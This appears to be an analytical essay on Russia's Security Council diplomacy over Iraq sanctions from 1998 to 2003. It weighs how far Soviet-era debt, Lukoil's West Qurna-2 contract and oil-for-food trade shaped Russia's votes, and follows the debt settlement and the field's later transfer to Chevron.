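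Russia first sought to close the file on Iraq's nuclear weapons, introducing a draft in late April that France and China supported and the United States strongly opposed. The Council set the draft aside on 27 April, according to the Jamestown Foundation. After Washington admitted that Iraq had made some progress on its nuclear obligations, a joint American-Russian statement in May seemed to settle the disagreement for a time.

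Russia tried again in July with a draft that would have declared Iraq in compliance on nuclear weapons and replaced inspections with less intrusive long-term monitoring. On 29 July the United States and Britain again kept the Council from acting. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow, Washington at Odds Over Iraq Sanctions* (1998) quotes Richardson as saying that Iraq "has made no progress" and has withheld information on weapon design, uranium enrichment and nuclear exports. This went further than Washington's position in the spring. The missing information was a better argument than the claim of no progress, because closing the nuclear file would have reduced the pressure on Iraq to hand that information over.

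Even if the Council had adopted the draft, the oil ban would have stayed in place until Iraq satisfied the Council on the other three types of weapon. The Russian Foreign Ministry saw the nuclear file as a first step and hoped the Council would discuss the oil embargo in October. A few days later, on 5 August, Iraq suspended its cooperation with inspections, which in effect cut off the evidence Russia needed for its next proposal. In September the Council, including Russia, voted in Resolution 1194 to cancel the October sanctions review.

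### The abstention on Resolution 1284

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 after Butler reported that it was still not cooperating, and Baghdad refused to let UNSCOM return. Russia, France and China called for an immediate end to the sanctions and a new, less intrusive inspection body, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Security Council Remains Split Over Policy Toward Iraq*. Britain and the Netherlands proposed suspending the oil embargo once a new agency found that Iraq had met its obligations. Russia rejected the proposal outright in the summer of 1999 but kept negotiating.

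The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Official Spokesman* (1999), issued on 1 November, called lifting the sanctions one of the main tasks of Russia's diplomacy on Iraq. It said Russia made no secret of its interest in "full-blooded cooperation" with the country, and it denied reports that Russian oil companies were breaking the embargo.

On 19 November Russia refused to extend the oil-for-food programme, the one part of the sanctions regime that needed regular renewal, for six months unchanged. It proposed abolishing the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales, doubling the allowance for oil-industry parts to $600 million and approving certain imports automatically. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Nixes Renewal of Unchanged Iraq-UN Oil-for-Food Program* reported that the United States did not object to these changes in principle but wanted them in the larger resolution under discussion. The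 Council extended the old terms for two weeks to gain time.

The larger resolution, Resolution 1284, came to a vote on 17 December and contained much of what Russia had asked for. It abolished the ceiling and required the 661 Committee to draw up lists of food, medicine and other basic goods that Iraq could import without its approval. A group of experts would speed up contracts for oil-industry parts, and the Council raised the allowance to $600 million the following March.

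In the resolution, the Council also asked experts to report within 100 days on ways of involving foreign oil companies in Iraq, "including investments". Six months earlier, Lukoil had reportedly asked Moscow to raise that subject. The Council committed only to receiving the report, so the clause authorised no work at West Qurna-2.

The hardest dispute was over suspending the trade bans. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and set out a sequence:

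1. UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency report that their monitoring system in Iraq is fully operational.
2. Iraq then cooperates with them "in all respects" for 120 days, including on the remaining disarmament tasks.
3. The Council approves financial controls to keep Iraq from buying banned goods.
4. The Council suspends the bans on Iraqi exports and on civilian imports for 120 days, and may renew the suspension.
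5. If either inspection body reports that Iraq has stopped cooperating, the suspension ends on the fifth working day unless the Council decides otherwise.

The Council stated only an "intention" to suspend the bans, so even if Iraq completed the first two steps, the suspension and each renewal would still need a vote that the United States could block. This was a poor basis for a long investment, because Lukoil's consortium did not expect stable output at West Qurna-2 until the seventh year, by which time the Council would have had to renew the suspension about twenty times.

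Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained, and the other eleven members voted in favour. *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), a United Nations press release on the debate, summarises Lavrov's explanation. He blamed the United States and Britain for the breakdown of inspections and said the vague wording on lifting the sanctions was meant to postpone that step endlessly. He also objected to the no-fly zones that American and British aircraft enforced over Iraq without the Council's authorisation. But he welcomed several changes, above all that the inspectors would judge Iraq's "progress" on its remaining tasks, because an earlier draft had required Iraq to complete them.

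Lavrov also said that nobody should assume Russia had to go along with enforcing this "imperfect resolution" by force just because it had abstained rather than blocked it. China asked why Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of the sanctions ending, and wanted the suspension to follow automatically from a favourable report. That would have prevented the United States from blocking relief at that stage.

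Iraq rejected the resolution and kept the inspectors out for nearly three years. Wagner notes that observers cited the three permanent members' abstentions as one reason Baghdad felt little pressure to comply. The resolution still lifted the ceiling on oil sales, so Iraq received the most valuable immediate concession without admitting any inspectors.

### The smart-sanctions dispute of 2001

The new George W. Bush administration wanted to shift the sanctions away from civilian trade, and Britain put the plan into a draft resolution in May 2001. Iraq would be able to buy most civilian goods without the 661 Committee's approval. It would still need approval for items on a "goods review list", which had possible military uses.

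According to Wagner, the list had three parts. The first covered items that inspectors linked to banned weapons. The second came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement on conventional arms and related technology, and the third came from an American document. The draft also aimed to bring Iraq's illegal oil exports under UN control, which would have deprived Baghdad of its main source of unsupervised income.

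The sponsors had hoped for a decision by the start of June, when the current phase of the oil-for-food programme expired. The Council could not agree, so it extended the programme by one month in Resolution 1352, which Russia supported. The resolution committed members to consider new arrangements for civilian trade and for "economic cooperation with Iraq in civilian sectors". Iraq stopped its legal oil exports in protest but continued to sell oil to its neighbours.

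#### Ivanov's letter and Lavrov's objections

In *Letter dated 15 June 2001*, Lavrov (2001) asked for a public meeting on the humanitarian situation and the implementation of all the Council's resolutions on Iraq. Two days later Aziz wrote that Iraq would have nothing to do with any resolution containing the American and British provisions, whichever country sponsored it. Over the weekend of 23 June, Igor Ivanov wrote to the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, that Russia "cannot allow" the British approach to pass. This implied a veto, though he did not use the word, because a permanent member has no other sure way to stop a resolution that has nine votes.

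Lavrov set out Russia's objections in the public debate on 26 June. The United Nations summary gives several:

- The plan would freeze the existing situation, because it offered no progress on disarmament and no path to the end of the sanctions.
- The list defined some goods in a way that would let members block projects essential to Iraq's energy and oil industries.
- The draft contained nothing on investment or economic projects, although Resolution 1352 had promised to consider economic cooperation.
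- Iraq had not consented to the plan, and its neighbours saw it as a threat to their own stability.
- Smart sanctions could damage the "legitimate trade and economic interests of many countries, including Russia".

His point about investment was partly wrong. Wagner reports that the British draft allowed foreign investment in civilian sectors but not in the oil industry, where Lukoil had its contract. The draft would not have let Iraq repay its old debts either. It therefore offered nothing for Russia's two largest stakes, and it threatened to change a trade in which Russian firms did well.

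James Cunningham, the acting American representative, replied that he could not understand the attack on a plan to lift sanctions on ordinary civilian trade. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, said that ordinary Iraqis would benefit at once and that Iraq was responsible for the failure of Resolution 1284. The draft would ease imports, as they said, but Lavrov was right that it provided no way to end the sanctions.

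Like Russia, France and China wanted foreign companies to be able to invest in Iraq. France had submitted its own draft on 19 June, which would have allowed foreign money into Iraq's oil industry and let Jordan go on buying Iraqi oil outside UN control. The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, told the Council that looser trade rules could not revive the economy without normal production. He put the value of the contracts then on hold at $3.2 billion. France and China worked on amendments to the British text, but Russia rejected it.

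#### The rival draft

Russia submitted its own draft, which Lavrov said contained clear criteria for suspending and then lifting the sanctions. McMahon (2001), reporting from the UN for RFE/RL, wrote that the draft would have suspended them indefinitely once Iraq let arms inspectors return.

Under Resolution 1284, the United States could end a suspension of the sanctions by blocking its renewal after 120 days. The draft's indefinite suspension would have lasted until the Council voted to restore the sanctions, which Russia could have vetoed, unless the text provided for an automatic return. The draft also required much less of Iraq, since the suspension would begin when the inspectors returned instead of after 120 days of cooperation. Cunningham dismissed the draft as having "very little substance", and it had no realistic chance of passing.

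On 29 June the United States announced that it had agreed on the contents of the goods list with Britain, France and China, which left Russia as the only permanent member holding out. A UN official told Wagner that the sponsors might force a vote to test whether Russia would use its veto. Russia's threat was enough to deter them, and on 3 July the Council unanimously extended the old programme by 150 days in Resolution 1360.

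#### What British officials said later

Two British officials later gave the Iraq Inquiry different explanations for Russia's refusal. Greenstock testified that the Russians would not accept a plan that prolonged the sanctions without giving Iraq "stepping stones" out of them. They "held out in July, they held out in November", he said. This matches what Lavrov had argued in public.

John Sawers, Tony Blair's foreign affairs adviser until 2001, gave a commercial explanation for Russia's position. In December 2009 testimony that appears in the Iraq Inquiry's report, he said senior Russians had told the British "authoritatively" that they were worried about their commercial position in Iraq. Iraq did not want the sanctions changed, and according to Sawers, the British understood that it had threatened to cut off all of Russia's contracts if Moscow agreed to a change. He said "the Russians were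 fairly open with us about that".

Sawers was well placed to know what the Russians told London, but he was speaking eight years later, named no Russian official and cited no document. He heard of the Iraqi threat only second-hand. Still, Aziz's letter of June 2001 confirms that Iraq opposed the plan, and Iraq had made similar threats in 1999. Sawers's account also fits Lavrov's open reference to Russia's economic interests, though Lavrov presented them as legitimate and harmed by the plan, and did not mention any Iraqi threat.

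Carne Ross, who had worked on Iraq at Britain's UN mission, told the inquiry that Washington was frustrated to meet a "Russian blockage" even when it tried to ease the sanctions. He said this helped Americans who argued that nothing could be done through the Council. Russia had preserved the existing programme but, by his account, had also helped to discredit the diplomatic alternative to war.

### The goods list and the return of inspectors in 2002

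Russia held out again when the extension expired in November 2001, but this time it accepted a deadline. Resolution 1382 of 29 November continued oil-for-food for another 180 days and attached a proposed goods review list. The Council promised to adopt the list by 30 May 2002, with any refinements its members agreed on. In return, the Council reaffirmed its commitment to a comprehensive settlement, "including any clarification necessary" to carry out Resolution 1284. Russia had demanded such clarification since 1999, but the Council did not say when it would provide it.

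American and Russian officials negotiated over the list in the following months, and on 14 May 2002 the Council adopted it unanimously in Resolution 1409. UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency would check import contracts against the list. Contracts for listed goods would go to the 661 Committee for approval, and all other civilian goods could enter Iraq without it.

The 2002 resolution was easier for Russia to accept than the British draft of 2001. It left out the controls on Iraq's smuggled oil, which Baghdad had most reason to resist. Russian exporters would gain from faster approvals, because the United States could no longer hold up contracts for goods that were not on the review list. Moscow had also been able to negotiate over the items that worried it.

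Washington also offered Russia a more direct commercial benefit. Newspapers reported in the spring of 2002 that it had lifted its holds on Russian contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The timing suggests a bargain, but Russia might have accepted the list anyway. Iraq reluctantly accepted the new rules, so Moscow did not have to choose between the resolution and its contracts.

Resolution 1409 did nothing for Russia's two larger stakes, the debt and the West Qurna-2 contract.

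By the autumn of 2002 the Council was debating whether the United States could invade Iraq. The United States and Britain wanted a resolution that threatened Iraq with force, while Russia and France wanted inspectors to return first and the Council to meet again before any military action. After eight weeks of negotiation, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November. In it, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Russia, France and China declared the same day that the resolution did not automatically authorize force, but the United States held that it did not need a second one.

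Two weeks later Russia and the United States pledged "full support" for the resolution, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint U.S.-Russia Statement on Iraq* (2002). They also backed the heads of the inspection bodies and called on Iraq to comply fully and immediately. Inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November, but under Resolution 1284 they still had to report that their monitoring system was fully operational before the 120 days of cooperation could begin.

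Russia supported the inspectors but did not vote for tighter trade controls. On 30 December 2002, three weeks after Iraq cancelled the Lukoil contract, the Council adopted Resolution 1454, which added items to the goods review list. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Russia and Syria abstained.

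## What became of the contract and the debt after 2002

By the end of 2002, the future of Lukoil's contract and Iraq's debt to Russia depended more on the United States than on Iraq. An American invasion would probably end the sanctions, but it would also remove the government that owed Russia money and had once given Lukoil its oilfield. Russia therefore asked the United States to guarantee its interests in Iraq before the war began.

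### The search for American guarantees

In October 2002 Mikhail Margelov, a parliamentary leader close to President Vladimir Putin, suggested that Russia not use its veto in return for a US guarantee of Russian economic interests in Iraq. Goldman writes that many observers expected Putin to end up with a deal of this kind. On 24 and 25 February 2003 Putin's chief of staff, Alexander Voloshin, met George W. Bush, Colin Powell and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, in Washington. Russian newspapers reported, and American sources largely agreed, that he had gone to exchange Russia's vote, or at least its abstention, for firm economic agreements.

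American officials had reportedly suggested an informal "gentleman's agreement" to respect Russia's interests. Drawing on interviews with officials from both countries, Notte (2017) found in *Russian-American Cooperation in the Middle East* that the Americans told a Russian delegation in early 2003 that they did not want Russian companies cut out of Iraqi oil, but made no explicit promises. One official called Iraq's oil sector a "big pie and growing". Moscow wanted a firmer commitment, but Valeri Fyodorov, director of a Russian think tank, said the talks had produced "expressions of sympathy but no guarantees".

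Goldman gives three American reasons for refusing:

- Iraq owed money to many countries, and Russia's claim should not come ahead of the others.
- American oil companies had been shut out of Iraq for years, so Washington saw no reason to promise Russian firms a privileged place there, possibly at American firms' expense.
- The United States did not control the price of oil and could not guarantee one.

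The last of these addressed a Russian worry about oil prices, which was separate from the debt and Lukoil's contract. Oil exports had earned Russia $25.3 billion in 2000, when the federal budget was $48 billion. Some analysts estimated that a fall of $6 a barrel could halve Russia's expected growth in 2003, and a new Iraqi government might pump enough oil to cause such a fall.

A firm deal would also have been hard to enforce. Russia would have had to deliver its side before the war, while the United States would have delivered afterwards, through an Iraqi government that did not yet exist. The United States could promise to use its influence with that government but could not make commitments on its behalf. Russia's abstention was also less useful than it seemed, because it would not have been enough to get a resolution through while France was threatening a veto too.

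Washington also made threats. On 12 March its ambassador in Moscow, Alexander Vershbow, reportedly told journalists that a Russian veto would damage relations, and named energy, missile defence and the space programme among the areas at risk. Igor Ivanov had already said that Russia would vote against a resolution authorising war. The United States and Britain dropped their draft resolution and invaded on 20 March.

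### Resolution 1483

The sanctions under Resolution 661 remained in force after the fall of Baghdad, and Iraq could not export oil freely until the Security Council passed a new resolution, which any permanent member could block. The United States had relied on this "reverse veto" for twelve years, but it now needed the other permanent members not to use it, and Russia alone could have kept the embargo in place.

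Moscow had long wanted the sanctions eased, but at first it opposed lifting them automatically. It argued that the Council's earlier resolutions still applied, so UN inspectors should return and establish whether Iraq had any banned weapons. It also wanted the oil-for-food programme to continue until the Council lifted the sanctions. The White House replied that the sanctions no longer served a "useful purpose" and that coalition forces would lead the search for weapons.

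Russia's legal position was more consistent than it looked. Paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 made disarmament the test for ending the oil ban, and Russia had said for years that the Council should apply that paragraph as written. But Notte also finds less principled motives. Russian officials wanted to see Washington embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and they wanted the sanctions to end slowly so that Russian companies, which had gained privileged trade under them, would have time to complete their oil-for-food contracts.

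The Council adopted Resolution 1483 on 22 May 2003, with Russia voting in favour. It lifted most of the economic sanctions and gave Russia part of what it had asked for:

- The oil-for-food programme would close after six months instead of at once.
- The Council would return later to the mandates of the weapons inspectors. Russia called this a success, while an American official told Notte that the Council had simply "kicked the issue down the road".
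- The United States and Britain accepted the status of occupying powers, which made them responsible under international law for security and humanitarian needs in Iraq.
- The UN would have a "vital role" in the country, though the resolution left most of the power with the occupiers.

Russia had good reasons not to hold out for more. A veto would have kept an embargo on a country that American troops already controlled and antagonised the government with the most influence over who worked in Iraq's oilfields. Notte writes that the Kremlin knew it had little leverage and wanted to bring Iraq back under the Council's authority quickly.

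Russian exporters benefited from the extra six months. When the programme closed in November 2003, Yuri Fedotov, a deputy foreign minister, said that more than $1.6 billion of Russian contracts had received priority. By his count, Russian companies had supplied $2.3 billion of goods and services between December 1996 and March 2003. American officials told Notte that they had extended the programme because they had no ready alternative, not because of Russian pressure.

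Before Russia agreed to the resolution, according to Notte, Washington also accepted that Lukoil's West Qurna-2 contract would be suspended, not annulled. No other company could sign for the field until a new Iraqi government was in place, so Lukoil would have a chance to settle the matter with that government. Notte's source is an interview Fedotov gave that June, so this is a Russian account of private talks.

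On those terms the understanding was generous to Lukoil, since Saddam's government had cancelled the contract the previous December. It protected the company against losing the field to a rival during the occupation, but did not oblige the next Iraqi government to recognise the contract.

The resolution did much less for Russia as a creditor. The embargo that had kept Iraq from paying was gone, but the Council protected Iraq's oil and oil revenue from creditors' claims until the end of 2007. In practice, this froze Iraq's debt to Russia until the creditors reached a settlement. Weiss counts the Council's willingness to hold off creditors among the new precedents that Iraq's case set.

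### Settling the debt

In September 2003 the G7 finance ministers asked the Paris Club to restructure Iraq's debt by the end of 2004. Bush appointed James Baker, a former secretary of state, to persuade the creditors. Baker went to Moscow in December, the same month the Pentagon closed bidding on $18.6 billion of reconstruction contracts to companies from countries that had opposed the war. He left without significant results. The Russians told him their position would depend, among other things, on "regard for Russia's economic interests in Iraq".

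Putin then received Abdul Aziz al-Hakim, the head of the Governing Council that the occupiers had set up in Baghdad. Al-Hakim said on 22 December that Moscow was ready to write off 65 per cent of the debt in return for favourable treatment of Russian companies, Dawn reported. According to Reuters (2004), the offer also depended on the Paris Club's approval. The offer added little to the cut that Russia had accepted on joining the Club. The energy minister, Igor Yusufov, used the visit to say that Lukoil and Zarubezhneft were ready to invest $4 billion in West Qurna, according to a Russian newspaper cited by Notte.

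Six weeks later Viktor Khristenko, a deputy prime minister, explicitly linked the debt to oil, saying it would be "unreasonable" to forgive Iraq's debt while it was unclear who would benefit from the country's oil.

The creditors disagreed about how much a country with Iraq's oil should have to pay. Until then, the Paris Club had cancelled debt mainly for the poorest countries and given others more time to pay. The United States reportedly wanted it to cancel 95 per cent of Iraq's debt, while France and Russia wanted 50 per cent. French President Jacques Chirac asked how he could explain to the 37 poorest and most indebted countries that Iraq would get more in one agreement than they had in ten years. Germany's support for 80 per cent decided the matter, according to a press account that Weiss cites.

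Russia was the last to approve the agreement, which the Club reached on 21 November 2004, as PBS NewsHour's *Nations Cancel Bulk of $39 Billion in Iraqi Debt* (2004) reported. Each creditor would cancel its share in three stages:

1. It would cancel 30 per cent on signing its own agreement with Iraq.
2. It would cancel another 30 per cent once Iraq had a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
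3. It would cancel the last 20 per cent after three years of that programme.

Iraq would repay the remaining fifth over 23 years, starting after a six-year grace period.

#### Reconciling the figures

Newspapers reported that Russia was forgiving between half and 93 per cent of the debt. Most of the figures can be reconciled, because Russia made two cuts and reporters did not always say which they were counting. According to Interfax's *Russia writes off over 92% of Iraqi debt* (2004), Putin explained at a press conference in December 2004 that Russia had agreed to give up as much as 60 per cent when it joined the Paris Club, and was now cancelling 80 per cent of what remained.

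A 60 per cent cut leaves 40 per cent of the debt, and a fifth of that is 8 per cent, so Russia would forgive 92 per cent. If the first cut is 65 per cent, the total comes to 93 per cent. The final settlement fits the higher rate. On 11 February 2008 Alexei Kudrin, the finance minister, announced that Russia was cancelling $12 billion of $12.9 billion. The steps were as follows:

| Step | Reduction | Russia's remaining claim |
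|---|---|---|
| Soviet-era debt with interest | None | $12.9 billion |
| Terms of joining the Paris Club | 65% | $4.5 billion |
| First two stages of the 2004 agreement | 60% of the $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Last stage | 20% of the $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion |

Weiss confirms the middle step of this calculation, reporting that Russia granted a 60 per cent reduction in February 2008 on a "reduced stock" of $4.5 billion. The last stage became due when the IMF completed its final review in December 2008. The Paris Club then announced that its members would cancel the remaining 20 per cent.

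Several other figures were approximations or mistakes:

- Reuters' *Russia will write off 90 pct of Iraq debt* (2004) quoted Putin four days after the Paris Club agreement, when he seems to have rounded the total down.
- Bloomberg's *Russia to write off half of Iraq debt, minister says* (2004) put Iraq's whole debt to Russia at $700 million to $1 billion. RFE/RL's *Russia Writes Off Iraq Debt For Possible Oil Stake* gave the same range for what would be left of $10.5 billion after the write-off. Bloomberg had probably taken the remainder for the total, and the "half" matches neither of the cuts.
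- The office of Iraq's president, Jalal Talabani, expected a 91 per cent reduction shortly before the signing in 2008, according to Emirates 24/7. This too was close to the final 93 per cent.
- The Financial Express' *Russia to agree remaining Iraqi debt write-off* (2008) reported that Moscow had already forgiven most of the debt and that about $10 billion remained. If the total was $12.9 billion, both statements cannot be true. Russia had promised the relief in 2004 but had not yet signed its agreement with Iraq, so the $10 billion was probably an estimate of the whole debt.

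Kudrin said Iraq would repay the last $900 million over 17 years, which matches the Paris Club's 23-year term minus its six-year grace period. On the Club's timetable, Iraq should make its final payment around the end of 2027.

### Lukoil's second contract, and whether debt relief bought it

After the Paris Club agreement, Russia still hoped for access to Iraqi oil in return for forgiving debt. Russian officials regarded debt forgiveness and the old oil contracts as inextricably linked, according to a newspaper report relayed by RFE/RL. Iraq's interim prime minister, Ayad Allawi, visited Moscow on 7 December 2004. Putin told reporters that Russia had forgiven more than any other Club member, though ten days later the United States cancelled its entire claim. He also said he believed Iraq would take "the interests of Russian companies" into consideration. Allawi in turn promised Russia a "leading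 role" in reconstruction, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq Offers Russia 'Leading Role' In Reconstruction* (2004). But Notte found that his delegation talked mainly about power stations, and not about West Qurna.

When Russia signed the final settlement in 2008, Kudrin named Lukoil as one of the companies ready to work in Iraq. Global Finance's *Russia Writes Off $12 Billion Iraqi Debt* called the write-off an "apparent effort" to help Lukoil and others win contracts there. That fairly describes what Moscow wanted, but the evidence that Iraq gave Lukoil the field in return is poor.

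Iraq's oil minister said in 2007 that Lukoil would get no special favours in any bidding, Dawn reported. In December 2009 Iraq auctioned West Qurna-2, the largest of 15 fields on offer. Lukoil and the Norwegian company Statoil won it by offering to work for a fee of $1.15 a barrel and to raise output to 1.8 million barrels a day. Early in 2010 they signed the final contract, which was to run for 20 years with a possible five-year extension. Unlike the 1997 agreement, it gave them no share of the oil to sell at a profit.

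If Iraq had given Lukoil the field in return for debt relief, it would probably have done so without an auction, or at least on generous terms. Lukoil won the field at auction, and its fee was below the range of $1.90 to $6 a barrel that The Moscow Times gave for Iraq's new contracts. An auction can conceal favouritism, but a company expecting it would have little reason to bid so low.

The timing also does not fit a trade of debt relief for an oil contract. Russia had signed away the debt almost two years before the auction, and The Financial Express reported at the time that it did so without reviving its demand for preferential access to oilfields. By then Russia had little debt relief left to withhold. Trend noted that the 2008 deal was made under the Paris Club agreement, which already committed Russia to the 80 per cent cut, and the cut before that dated from 1997. American officials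 told Notte that they saw Russian relief as a "limited gesture", since Iraq could not pay.

A weaker version of the claim may still be true. A dispute over $12.9 billion could have made Iraq less willing to accept a Russian bidder, and the settlement removed that risk. The 2003 understanding may also have helped by keeping other companies away from the field in the first months of the occupation. Both would have given Lukoil a chance to compete, which is much less than Moscow had asked for.

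### Sanctions on Lukoil and the arrival of Chevron

Commercial production began in March 2014, seventeen years after the first contract. By then Lukoil held the whole 75 per cent foreign share (Saeed, *Iraq inks preliminary agreement with Chevron for giant West Qurna oil field*), and an Iraqi state company held the rest. Output never came near the target of 1.8 million barrels a day, which Iraq and Lukoil lowered to 1.2 million. In recent years the field produced 400,000 to 480,000.

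In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Lukoil and on Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, to increase the pressure on Moscow over its war in Ukraine. Sanctions again hindered Lukoil at West Qurna-2, but this time they applied to the company rather than to Iraq. They were also national measures rather than Security Council ones, so Russia could not veto them and its Council seat gave it no say in when they would end.

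Iraq stopped all cash and oil payments to Lukoil, and SOMO, the state oil marketer, cancelled three cargoes of the company's crude. Early in November Lukoil declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control kept it from fulfilling the contract. It warned that it would leave if nothing changed within six months, according to JPT's *Lukoil Declares Force Majeure at West Qurna-2*. (Shafaq News' *Chevron enters race for Iraqi oilfield West Qurna 2* dates the declaration to 19 November, but JPT describes a letter from the start of the month.) Lukoil had tried to sell its foreign assets to the Swiss trading company Gunvor, but the US Treasury refused to license the sale.

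In December, Baghdad invited several US companies to compete to replace Lukoil at the field, and Chevron and ExxonMobil showed interest. Mahmoud (2026), in *Chevron replaces Lukoil at Iraq’s West Qurna 2 amid US sanctions fallout*, reported that Iraq moved in January 2026 to take over operations through the state-run Basra Oil Company. The following month, Iraq hired an Italian contractor and a local one to help maintain production.

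On 23 February Basra Oil Company, Lukoil and Chevron signed a framework agreement. Lukoil's contract would pass temporarily to Basra Oil Company, which would assign it to Chevron once the two had negotiated new terms. Chevron got exclusive negotiating rights for a year. Lukoil and Basra Oil Company had separately agreed to settle what they owed each other, subject to the Iraqi cabinet's approval. Further steps needed clearance from the US Treasury, so the American government had a say in both Lukoil's departure and the choice of its successor. American diplomats attended the signing, and one, Tom Barrack, praised the deal as part of President Donald Trump's vision for the Middle East.

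This was not yet a contract to develop the field. In October 2026 Chevron agreed to pay a $200 million advance on its signing bonus, according to *Chevron commits $200 million toward West Qurna 2 contract* (Van Heuvelen, 2026). On 3 November the oil ministry said that the two sides had reached agreements on the contract and expected to sign before the end of the year (Lee, 2026, *Chevron and Iraq Near Deal on West Qurna 2 Contract*). Two weeks later, UA.News' *Iraq and Chevron agree West Qurna-2 development terms* relayed a trade report that they had settled the commercial terms, with a working target of 800,000 barrels a day. They had still not signed by then, and Basra Oil Company was running the field.

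### What Russia hoped for and what it received

| Stake | What Russia hoped for | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-era debt | $7 billion in hard currency and oil, which Iraq promised in 1996 to start repaying once sanctions ended | $900 million, payable over 17 years |
| West Qurna-2 | A share of 600,000 barrels a day for 23 years | A fee of $1.15 a barrel on 400,000 to 480,000 barrels a day, for less than 12 years |
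| Oil-for-food trade | Continued privileges while the programme lasted | Priority for $1.6 billion of contracts, then the end of the programme |

The $900 million was worth about $350 million in 2008, at the 10 per cent discount rate used for the earlier estimates, if Iraq pays it in 17 equal yearly instalments from 2011 without interest. Interest would raise that figure, but Russia was still recovering only a few cents on each dollar it claimed.

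Lukoil did better. At about 86 cents a barrel, its share of the fee on 400,000 to 480,000 barrels a day would have been $126 million to $151 million a year before tax. Between March 2014 and November 2025, that would have totaled roughly $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. These figures assume steady output and an unchanged fee, so the true total was probably lower. Even the top of the yearly range is just below the $153 million to $307 million a year estimated for Lukoil at full output under the 1997 contract.

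That comparison makes the second contract look better than it was, because the estimate for the first assumed oil at 1990s prices. In early 2014 a barrel sold for more than $100, about five times its price in 1997. Lukoil could have kept part of the increase under a production-sharing agreement, unless Iraq had insisted on renegotiating, but almost all of it went to Iraq under the fee contract.

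## Did the debt and the contracts decide Russia's votes?

Many observers thought the hope of debt repayment and oil drove Russia's votes. Russia recovered little of the debt, and Lukoil never pumped oil under the 1997 contract, but officials in Moscow could not know this when they decided how to vote. Stepanova (2002), in *Russia and U.S. Policy Toward Iraq*, called the main motives of Russian policy "clearly economic and geoeconomic". She worked at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, a leading Russian research institute. Goldman reported a widespread belief that Russia, very short of hard currency, took Iraq's side in the 1990s partly to get Iraq to repay its debt.

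For the stakes to have decided the votes, five things must be true:

1. The stakes were large for the Russian state.
2. Russia could profit from them only if the Council lifted the sanctions.
3. The people who set Russia's vote cared about them.
4. Russia voted as the stakes required.
5. No other motive would have led Russia to vote the same way.

The last claim is the hardest to establish, because Russia might have voted as it did with no money at stake at all.

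### How large the stakes were

How much Russia would have gained if the sanctions had ended sooner is a better measure of its incentive than the full debt. The $8 billion debt equalled a sixth of Russia's $48 billion federal budget in 2000, but Iraq could not have paid it in a single year, and the Paris Club's terms had cut what Russia could claim. The last two rows of the table use the earlier estimates, in which the sanctions end after two years instead of seven.

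| Measure | Amount | Share of the 2000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Debt as politicians and newspapers gave it | $8 billion | 17% |
| Debt after the Paris Club's 65 per cent cut | About $3 billion | 6% |
| Gain on the reduced debt from an earlier end to the sanctions | $0.9 billion | 2% |
| Gain on West Qurna-2 from an earlier end to the sanctions | $0.3–0.6 billion | About 1% |

The gain from the oilfield would have gone to Lukoil and its partners, so the Russian budget would have received only taxes and the profits of the state-owned firms among them.

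The debt mattered more in the late 1990s. In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on part of its own debt, and by the end of the year the rouble had lost more than two-thirds of its dollar value. Each dollar Iraq owed was then worth about three times as many roubles as before, and the Russian government was struggling to pay its bills.

High oil prices soon eased Russia's shortage of cash. In *Prepared Testimony by Celeste Wallander Before the House International Relations Committee Hearing*, Wallander (2003) put Russia's growth at 9 per cent in 2000, 5 per cent in 2001 and 4 per cent in 2002, with the budget in surplus. Yet Russia held out longest against the United States and Britain in 2001, over smart sanctions, when it needed Iraq's money less than it had two years earlier, so a shortage of cash cannot explain that refusal.

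Trade with Iraq is harder to measure. Stepanova put it at $4 billion in 2001 and thought it could grow tenfold without sanctions. She also wrote that Russia's contracts with Iraq were worth more than those with all other Arab states combined. Wallander counted only $187 million of Russian exports to Iraq in 2001, about 0.2 per cent of Russia's total exports of $101.6 billion. Most of the difference is probably Iraqi oil that Russian firms bought and resold abroad. The Heritage Foundation's *Investigate the United Nations Oil-for-Food Fraud* cites a calculation by the Times of London that Russian companies received $7.3 billion of business from the oil-for-food programme between 1996 and 2003. That is close to the usual figure for the debt, but it is turnover, of which the companies kept only a fraction.

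The size of that fraction depends on how cheaply Iraq sold its oil. Stepanova wrote that it traded at two-thirds of the average world price, which would have made the resellers very rich. Such a large discount is unlikely for legal cargoes, because UN experts checked the price. The economists Hsieh and Moretti estimate that Iraq collected up to $2 billion in bribes by underpricing its oil, or roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the programme's sales. A discount of a third would have left Baghdad and its customers far more than that to share.

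Wallander thought the kind of goods Russia sold to Iraq mattered more than the amount. Iraq bought Volga cars, grain harvesters and power-station equipment, which Russian factories could sell in few other places. She cited Russian estimates that Russian industry could lose $2.5 billion if its contracts with Saddam's government fell through. The stakes were therefore large for particular companies and factories, but moderate for the Russian state except in the years around the default.

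### What a Russian vote could achieve

While the sanctions lasted, Russia could not collect the debt and Lukoil could not develop its field. But Russia's vote could not lift the sanctions, because the United States could veto any resolution to end them. Stepanova, who thought that economic interests drove Russia's policy, accepted that Russia could not get any initiative through the Security Council if the United States opposed it. Russia's privileged trade in Iraqi oil, by contrast, depended on the sanctions staying in place.

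The debt and the Lukoil contract, Russia's two largest stakes, gave it a reason to please Washington as well as Baghdad. The National Interest's *Bush, Putin and Saddam*, published in the months before the war, argued that Saddam could not deliver the debt payments or the oilfields even without an invasion, because the United States would not agree to lift the sanctions, so Russia could best pursue both by working with Washington.

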